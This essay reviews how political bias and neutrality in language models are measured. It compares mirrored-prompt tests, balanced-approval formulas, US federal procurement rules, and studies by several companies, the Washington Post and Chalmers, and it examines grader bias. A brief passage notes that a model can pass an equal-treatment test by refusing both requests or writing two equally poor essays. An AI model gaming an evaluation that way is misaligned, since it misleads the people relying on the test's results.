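Testers can send a model mirror-image requests, as some AI companies do, so that they don't have to find a midpoint. For example, they might ask for one essay in favour of a carbon tax and one against it, then check whether the model helps equally with both. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models in 16 languages and rated 14.5% of such pairs as unequal. The unequal pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and leaned the same way for all the models.

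Unequal treatment is good evidence that a model leans one way only if the two requests are equivalent. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader they named, and asked which was more plausible. US Democrats received 600 positive associations and 43 negative ones, while Republicans received 48 positive and 580 negative. The results for India showed no such simple divide, and the governing BJP received the most associations of both kinds.

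The American gap is too large to dismiss, but the leaders compared were the Democrats Biden, Obama and Kennedy and the Republicans Trump, Nixon and Bush. Nixon resigned over a scandal, so a model that rates a sentence about misconduct as more plausible with his name in it may be reflecting history rather than favouring a party. Deciding whether two leaders are comparable takes judgement, and that judgement is sometimes political. A model can also pass a test of equal treatment by refusing both requests or by writing two equally bad essays.

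### Why neutrality may be impossible, and how to approximate it

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these candidates could be fully neutral. A moderate view is still a political position, so the spectrum has no neutral point. The ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden.

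Technical obstacles, such as biased training data and the randomness of models' answers, can also make a model favor one side in a single conversation even if it is neutral on average. Developers can reduce these problems with better data and more testing. The philosophical arguments concern unavoidable bias, since they would apply even to a perfectly built system.

One could object that if there is no neutral point, nothing can be closer to it. Fisher and colleagues rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

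| Level | Approximation | What it means | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Stating a fact can look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the lean | The answer can still sway people |
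| One system | Uniform neutrality | It responds alike whoever asks | Everyone gets generic answers |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own lean | Users may become more fixed in their views |
| One system | System transparency | Its developer publishes its lean | The lean remains |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leans compete | Users must compare them |

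Each approximation of neutrality sets its own standard, and a system can come closer to that standard even if no overall neutral point exists. But the standards conflict. A system that mirrors each user's views can't also give everyone the same answers, so a test that expects the same answers for everyone would rate it as biased for doing what its makers intended. Anyone who builds a test of a model's views therefore has to say which approximation it measures.

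Fisher and colleagues also tested their scheme on several models, choosing a desired response for each type of question. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it on about 21%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and agreement in the human check was only 75%, so the test is more a demonstration of the scheme than a ranking of the models. Fisher and colleagues suggest publishing a "political nutrition label" for each system, with separate results for economic and social views and for different countries and languages.

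### Equal approval from opposing groups

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes defining neutrality as "maximum equal approval". A neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejects defining a neutral model as one that never changes anybody's mind, because good arguments sometimes persuade people, and such a model would have to hide them or even lie.

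Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula and tested it. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of response y to prompt x. A response is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest imbalance:

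y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y in P(x)

The researchers chose 20 disputed US issues and, for each, a policy question that people could be for or against. They took 10 prompts per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight responses to each prompt. Five were default responses, each from a different model. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one supporting each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

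Each of 7,434 people in the United States rated one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it. They said how much they agreed with "I approve of this AI response", and their answers were scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with the midpoint at 0.5.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | Share of issues where it was the most neutral |
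|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 60% |

Grok's default and the balanced response have the same average difference in approval between liberals and conservatives, but both groups preferred the balanced response, so the definition requires high approval as well as equal approval. Opposing leans also offset each other in Grok's average, since its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation. The other four defaults were more popular with liberals overall, though most defaults did better with conservatives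 on school vouchers and hate speech.

The balanced response was the most neutral on 12 of the 20 issues. This makes it the best of the eight tested, but a better one may exist. Its scores are also moderate, because 0.75 corresponds to plain "agree". Only GPT wrote balanced responses, so the experiment can't show how well other models would do with the same instructions.

Among both liberals and conservatives, approval fell by less than 10% on average when people read a balanced response instead of one written for their own side. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on shifting police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced answer on school vouchers objected that the question did not have two sides. People who think this way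 will see an answer that includes both sides as biased, however it is worded.

### What equal approval still presupposes

Stray and colleagues had to choose a set of issues before they could measure approval. They picked 20 by hand, guided by earlier research and by surveys of what Americans consider important. A model's average difference depends on this list, since liberals may approve of its answers more on one issue and conservatives more on another. The researchers suggest using survey data or legislative votes to find disputed issues, but the list would then depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the surveys and bills.

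Evaluators must also choose how to divide people into sides. On abortion, the study grouped people by whether they thought it should be legal in all or most cases, which puts those who would allow it with strict limits alongside those who want no limits. For issues with more than two positions, Stray and colleagues mention a rule from the theory of fair representation. Under this rule, with n people and k sides, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people gets a position that represents it. The threshold is the same for every group, but it depends on k, which someone must choose. Among 1,000 people, for example, such a group of 150 is guaranteed representation only if there are at least seven sides.

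Giving the sides equal weight needs a defence too. Critics of formal equality argue that treating a powerful and a weak group alike preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one. Someone who thinks an answer should reflect how many people hold each view could object that this gives the small side too much influence. The formula can accommodate that view with a different measure of imbalance, but it can't determine which measure is right.

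All the participants were in the United States, and an answer that is balanced there may not be balanced elsewhere. The neutral point can also vary with language. Amayuelas and colleagues asked models for supporting, opposing and neutral passages on each topic and measured where the neutral ones fell between the other two. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. A company that wants the same neutral point for users in Brazil and Japan can't assume that translating its prompts will achieve this.

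The method also works best when values can be separated from facts. For example, the study asked about carbon taxes, not about whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues concede that most real disputes mix values and facts, but they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy. They have not tested this, and a false belief that both sides share would still go uncorrected because neither would object to it.

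### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", for language models that federal agencies buy. In December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

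Under the second principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so a user can ask for a partisan speech. The words "readily accessible" also seem to allow a built-in lean if users can easily see it, much like the transparency options that Fisher and colleagues describe.

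Under the memo, agencies must ask sellers for at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also request the seller's own bias evaluations and methods. The memo's example, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", resembles checking whether a model treats opposing requests equally. But the memo doesn't require this or any other particular test, and it doesn't define a neutral point or a passing score.

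The ban on encoding partisan judgements also depends on intent, which an outlook test can't measure. Aldahoul and colleagues compared versions of three model families from before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The raw versions were mostly near the political centre, and the trained ones were close to the average strong Democrat. This suggests that the training caused much of the lean, but not that developers intended it.

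Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes the memo for relying on companies' evaluations of their own products, without specific criteria or independent testing. The memo also requires agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. An argument for this flexibility is that a model that summarizes cybersecurity incidents needs different checks from one that answers the public's questions, and the memo notes that neutrality will probably matter less for the first.

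Agencies have since begun to write more detailed rules. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause, and in August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final language was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), and the Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

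Under M-26-04 alone, two companies could measure neutrality differently and both report success. One might show that its model helps equally with opposing requests, while the other might show that its model's answers match average US opinion. An agency that wants to compare them would have to choose a neutral point itself and ask both companies for results on the same test.

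## Writing prompts and grading answers in tests of political views

Tests of political views can produce very different results, as two tests of ChatGPT show. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Eight months later, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reported on a Washington Post test in which 80% of the answers from the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments.

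Both figures could be right. A test of political views needs topics, prompts, a rule for what counts as bias, and a grader (the person or model that scores the answers). Changing any of these can change the result.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) checked whether six models gave equal help with opposing political requests. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, had six models write about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues before the country's 2026 election.

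| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Schaul (Washington Post) | Bruinsma and colleagues (Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 100, from US party platforms and cultural disputes | 150, mostly from current US politics | More than two dozen questions by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers | 107, of which 97 come from Swedish voting questionnaires |
| Prompts | About 500, with five slants per topic | 1,350 mirrored pairs | Direct questions, with a 30-word limit on answers | 77 writing tasks, each in a neutral, positive and negative form |
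| What counts as bias | Five kinds of behaviour, such as one-sided coverage | Unequal help for the two sides | Giving only left-leaning or only right-leaning arguments | No single rule; texts for or against a proposal, compared with parties' positions |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A reporter, with a model as a check | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Published materials | Sample prompts and simplified grading instructions | All prompts and grading instructions | Code and further analysis | All issues and writing tasks |

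### Who chooses the topics

All four tests rely on other people's judgments about which issues are disputed. OpenAI took many topics from party platforms, so an issue that both parties ignore is less likely to appear. Most of the Swedish issues come from voting questionnaires, which are meant to distinguish the parties.

Test makers also have to decide how much weight to give each topic. Anthropic counted every topic equally, as did Bruinsma and colleagues, which can hide a lean on the topics people care about most. For example, a model that always favours one side on ten of 150 topics, and neither side on the rest, would score 93% with equal weights. It would score only 60% if topics were weighted by their share of people's political requests and those ten made up 40%. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure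 of importance.

With few questions, a single topic can also change the result. If the Post asked about 27 questions, each counted for nearly four percentage points, and the 80% figure has a standard error of about 8 points as an estimate for similar questions. Even allowing for that error, 80% is far from an even balance.

These tests may not reflect what people ask chatbots. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the US elections wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. A test built from national party disputes would largely miss these requests, and a prompt about a race between two judges without party labels has no obvious liberal and conservative version.

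### What mirrored prompts cancel

OpenAI wrote five prompts on each topic: a neutral one, a mild and an emotionally charged one from a liberal perspective, and the same two from a conservative perspective. On border policy, the charged liberal prompt includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

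OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. This could mean the models agree more readily with liberals, or that the liberal prompts were more extreme. It is hard to tell which, because the prompts on a topic often ask for different things. For example, the mild liberal prompt on the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mild conservative one asks what an open border would cost.

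Mirrored prompts, such as requests for a persuasive essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy, reduce this problem because the task is the same for both sides. Suppose a grader scores both essays for quality, and the scores are

score(left essay) = b + m + g

score(right essay) = b − m − g

Here b is everything the two requests share, such as the difficulty of the topic and any clumsy wording. The model's favour towards the left is m, and the grader's is g. Subtracting one score from the other gives

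gap = 2(m + g)

The shared part b cancels, and so does any slant in the wording if the two prompts are slanted equally in opposite directions. Deciding whether two requests are equivalent takes judgement, as the comparison of American presidents showed.

Mirroring doesn't cancel the grader's lean. If a model favours the right by one point (m = −1) and the grader favours the left by one point (g = 1), the gap is zero and the model looks even-handed. Mirroring also doesn't change which topics are chosen or how they are weighted, and it assumes that each topic has two sides.

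In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of the pairs even-handedly, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures don't show which side the uneven pairs favoured. If a model fails on 5% of 1,350 pairs, the failures, about 68 in all, could be evenly divided or all favour one party.

Even-handedness also differs from balance within an answer. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, but only 35% of its responses acknowledged opposing views. A model can write two equally one-sided essays on request and still treat both sides the same. The Post's test looked at one answer at a time, so either essay would have counted as one-sided.

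Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions. The Claude models ran with the instructions Anthropic gives them on its website, which include a request for even-handedness. Grok and Llama also ran with their makers' instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so they may account for part of the gap between GPT-5 and the Claude models. Running every model both with and without instructions would show how much.

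### When a neutral prompt already takes a side

Bruinsma and colleagues combined each issue with writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as essays, speeches and tweets. Their example of a neutral prompt is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already calls for reasons in favour. The positive and negative versions add that this is a good or a bad idea.

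This may explain why, with neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The researchers scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it) and averaged the scores for each issue. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The first proposal is socially liberal and the second is conservative, so these scores probably reflect a tendency to argue for whatever proposal the prompt names.

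Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act. A general habit of agreeing can't explain why it moved in a conservative direction on both, since the proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok also supported several strict policies on migration and crime more than the other models did. This is good evidence of a difference between models, even though the prompts are a poor guide to which position should count as zero.

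The results varied a good deal between tasks, which the average does not show. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts with only supporting arguments, 20 with only opposing ones and 25 that were roughly balanced or unclear. A user who asked for a tweet could have got the opposite view from one who asked for a report.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues. They coded each party's answer as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the distance between party and model. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

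A small distance between a model and a party does not necessarily mean that they agree. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be 1 plus the share of issues on which the party gave a strong answer (−2 or +2). The closest party would be the one with the fewest strong answers, whatever its politics. If a party answered strongly on half of the issues, its distance from the balanced model would be 1.5, about the same as the real models' distance from the Social Democrats.

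Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says that the models usually placed themselves in the middle of Swedish politics. The figures support the weaker conclusion that the study found no clear preference for any party. Failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that a model is in the middle, especially when the measure pulls balanced texts towards parties with mild answers.

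### What a 30-word limit does to balance

The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and not in the first person. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers who wrote the questions had used the same instructions but allowed longer answers.

A model can give a balanced answer in 30 words. For instance, a model asked about taxing the rich could write: "Supporters say higher taxes on the wealthy fund services and reduce inequality. Opponents say they discourage investment and are easy to avoid. Economists disagree about how large these effects are." Gemini gave both left and right positions in more than 90% of its answers, so the limit didn't force models to take a side.

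The prompt's instructions may still have made one-sided answers more common. When the answer must be very short, a model that usually answers a question and then adds objections has to drop one or the other, and the ban on the first person rules out saying "I don't take sides on this". Schaul quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The test is therefore good evidence about very short answers, but it can't show how often ChatGPT is one-sided when it writes several paragraphs.

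Every model had the same word limit, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves, but the limit could still affect some models more than others. The Post could check this by asking the same questions with limits of 30, 100 and 300 words. If OpenAI's model gave both sides at 300 words, the finding would be about how it shortens answers. Otherwise, the limit would be a poor explanation for its one-sided answers.

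One of the Post's findings doesn't depend on comparing lengths. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. A developer's stated aims are therefore a poor guide to how its model answers under these conditions.

### How 80% and 0.01% can both be true

OpenAI's estimate and the Post's differ most in their denominators. OpenAI divided by all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and computer code, while the Post divided by answers to political questions.

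Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai during one week involved politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. On Election Day, the share of political conversations on Claude.ai rose to about 10%. A chatbot's overall rate of political bias can therefore nearly double around an election even if it answers political questions the same way.

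The denominator can't explain the whole difference if the Post's questions are typical of political use. If 80% of political answers were one-sided and 5.75% of responses were political, 4.6% of all responses would be one-sided, which is 460 times OpenAI's upper limit. The two results could describe the same behaviour only if questions like the Post's accounted for fewer than one response in 8,000. That may be plausible, since Anthropic found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, although that is a narrower kind of request.

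The tests also used different models. OpenAI's test covered GPT-5 and two older models, GPT-4o and o3. Schaul tested ChatGPT in 2026 through a developer interface with the Post's own instructions, but doesn't name the model version. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

The definitions of bias are closer than the results suggest. OpenAI counts five kinds of behaviour as bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
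- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political request without a valid reason

An answer that only argues for abolishing the electoral college, as one of ChatGPT's did in the Post's test, would probably count as one-sided coverage under these rules. The two tests' results differ mainly in how often such answers occur in the situations chosen for each test.

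OpenAI's estimate also requires a very large sample and a very accurate grader. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 responses, none of them biased. If the grader wrongly flagged one neutral response in 1,000, the measured rate would be ten times too high. OpenAI reports neither its sample size nor the grader's error rate, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the estimate is.

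### Different rules for different requests

Under a rule that every answer must present both sides, a model would fail for writing the persuasive essay a user asked for. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by making the standard depend on the request. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write its flowchart, which first sorts prompts into types such as factual, loaded and normative. A model should argue one side when asked to, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a question about values.

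Experts who independently applied these rules agreed well (Krippendorff's α of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are neutral. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are debatable. They describe the main principles but keep the full flowcharts secret, so critics can't check each distinction the rules make.

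Four models received 3,135 prompts in May 2026. GPT-5.5 passed the neutrality test on 74.8% of them. Among its failures with a clear direction, left-leaning answers outnumbered right-leaning ones by 15.5 to 1. For Grok 4.3, right-leaning failures outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4.2 to 1.

A few errors can change such ratios a lot. GPT-5.5 failed on about 790 prompts. If all of these had a clear direction, a ratio of 15.5 to 1 would mean about 742 left-leaning answers and 48 right-leaning ones. Reclassifying 40 left-leaning answers as right-leaning would cut the ratio to about 8 to 1, though the overall lean would still be to the left.

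Comparing the tests shows which conclusions depend on the method:

| Developer | Pairs treated even-handedly (Anthropic) | Answers judged neutral (Wilde and colleagues) | Short answers (Schaul) | Issues with mostly balanced texts (Bruinsma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 83.0% | Both sides in over 90% | 43 of 107 |
| Anthropic | 94% to 95% | 82.2% | No overall figure given | 31 of 107 |
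| OpenAI | 89% | 74.8% | Left only in 80% | 77 of 107 |
| xAI | 96% | 70.1% | Left only more often than right only | 9 of 107 |

Google's models come first or second in every test with comparable figures. The tests used different versions and have different weaknesses, so this consistency is better evidence than any single score. OpenAI's models gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test but the most balanced texts in Swedish. The Swedish study used a version from May 2026, only a month before the Post published its results, so a newer model may not explain the difference. The longer texts could explain it, as could the different language, issues or tasks.

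### The grader is part of the test

Hiring people to read 148,000 texts would be slow and expensive, so most of these tests use a model as the grader. Every score then depends on the grader, so changing it in effect changes the test, even if the prompts stay the same.

The audit of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, shows how large the effect can be. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* compares 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from many countries. Four models graded every article for bias on a five-point scale:

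| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

If Claude were the only grader, 85% of Grokipedia's articles would seem biased, compared with only 16% if DeepSeek were. Yet all four graders rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. As with the model scores in earlier examples, the comparison is more stable than the absolute scores.

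The grades also showed patterns by ideology, based on political scientists' ratings of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were somewhat more favourable to those from parties that support gay and transgender equality. Nobody has yet checked these grades against human readers' judgments, so a lean shared by all four graders could still affect the result.

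Grok rated its own Grokipedia articles as less neutral than Wikipedia's, though by the smallest margin of the four models. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than it gave itself. These results count against crude favouritism towards a model's own work, but they don't rule out a subtler kind, in which a grader rates familiar phrasing as more neutral.

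#### What agreement between graders can show

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade some of the same pairs. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed on only 85%.

These percentages look higher than they are because most pairs pass. The average score for even-handedness across the six models was about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them:

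0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

An agreement of 92% is therefore only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, assuming both graders passed about 90% of pairs.

Graders can agree perfectly and still be biased. If two graders both favour the left by one point, g is 1 for each, and they will agree on every gap but both be wrong. Models may well share such a lean because they learn from much of the same text. People may agree less often than models because their politics differ. In that case, their disagreement is useful information about what the public would call fair, and replacing them with more consistent models would hide it.

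The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* looks at where the graders differed on a sample of 250 prompts. Their even-handedness grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do the task, for example because it said only that the issue was complex. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

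The grading instructions left open how much the quality of an argument should count, and each model weighed it differently. Anthropic could make the graders more consistent by stating the rule more precisely, but unlike correcting a wrong capital in an answer key, this would require deciding whether a vague answer to one side is unfair. Most people would probably say it is if the other side got a full essay. It is harder to agree on how much more persuasive one essay may be than the other.

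The two graders also used different scoring methods. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible verdicts, while GPT-5 gave only a verdict. Anthropic therefore couldn't set the same confidence threshold for both, and some of their disagreement may come from the scoring methods rather than politics.

#### A rubric from the company's own rules

OpenAI wrote reference answers to its prompts to illustrate the standards of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It used these answers to develop the grading instructions and check the grader. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers of all the models in the test, including its own.

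The result measures how well OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's rules. It is reasonable for a company to test this, and a user can compare the score with the published rules. But more testing can't show that the rules are the right ones, and someone who thinks a model should state its opinions openly, or decline to discuss politics, would need different instructions.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias scores by about 30%. Even the reference answers don't score zero, so a fall in the score is hard to interpret without knowing how the best available answers score. If the reference answers scored 0.05, a model that improved from 0.10 to 0.07 would have cut its score by 30% but its distance from the reference answers by 60%.

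A nonzero score for the reference answers could mean that the grader is too strict, the answers have faults, or some rules conflict. For instance, an answer that corrects a loaded question may look dismissive of the user. OpenAI could publish the reference answers with their scores so readers could judge which explanation fits.

#### How to check a grader for a lean

Testers need to check a grader against something other than a similar model. They could collect pairs of essays, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, that readers from both sides consider equally good, then see whether the grader scores them equally. If it consistently gives the left-leaning essays one point more, testers can subtract that point as an estimate of the grader's lean or choose another grader.

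The testers would still have to choose the readers, much as Stray and colleagues had to choose the sides in their measure of balanced approval. But the testers could publish their choice, and others could repeat the check with different readers. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to code, but had not completed that check when they published. Until they do, a poor grasp of Swedish politics in Gemini 2.5 Flash could affect all their comparisons as much as a political lean could.

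The Post had a reporter sort the answers by hand and then used an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to sort repeated runs. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. This is reassuring about the repeated runs, especially since an OpenAI model confirmed a result unflattering to OpenAI. A second person with different politics would have been a better check on the categories.

### The companies' newer results

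Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) continues to report the company's measure, with scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also says that three outside organizations are helping with a broader review of how the models handle free expression and politics.

Anthropic's October post on the midterms reports even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot. The site did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new scores on the Anthropic pages it checked. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 95% comes from better models and how much from changes to the test.

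The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own. Two graders from outside Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with a score of 99%, but also with a lower one. A model that was even-handed on only 90% of such pairs would still pass at least 34 of 36 about 29% of the time.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room to measure further improvement. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, and its instructions to the model describe much the same behaviour that the test rewards. The high scores show that this training has worked for short requests of the kinds tested. Harder tests might use long conversations or local disputes, which the model has had less training on.

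OpenAI has published less. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, says that the company monitors its models for bias and refers to the 2025 evaluation, but it gives no new score. The 0.01% estimate therefore applies to the ChatGPT of 2025 and does not measure bias in newer models.

### Which weaknesses the makers can fix

The procedure for ability tests can also sort the weaknesses of these four tests, provided that their makers state which kind of neutrality they claim to measure:

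| Test | Correctable | Disclosable | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charged prompts that aren't properly mirrored; no outside grader | Size of the traffic sample and the grader's error rate | Whether the company's own rules define objectivity |
| Anthropic | Different instructions for different models | Which side the uneven pairs favour, and scores by topic | How similar two answers must be in quality |
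| Schaul | Only one length limit; only one human coder | Exact model versions, and the word limit beside the main result | Whether every question deserves two sides |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | "Neutral" prompts that ask for one side; unfinished human check | Equal weights for all issues; no earlier conversation with the user | Which position between the parties counts as the middle |

The Swedish study has a few smaller faults that are easy to correct. One of its 107 policy proposals is the question "How does AI affect society?", which nobody can support or oppose. DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank texts, nearly all because it had reached the length limit, and the researchers noticed only after they had finished collecting responses. They disclose this and recommend retrying such requests in future.

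The Post also asked whether the United States should use its military to take new territory for resources, and this question can't be repaired in the same way. Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model argued for conquest. By the Post's measure, Gemini's answer was the balanced one. Someone who thinks conquest has no legitimate defence would call that answer a failure, and OpenAI's rule requires balance only where several legitimate views exist. A tester who adds prompts or replaces the grader will still have to decide whether there are several legitimate views on conquest.
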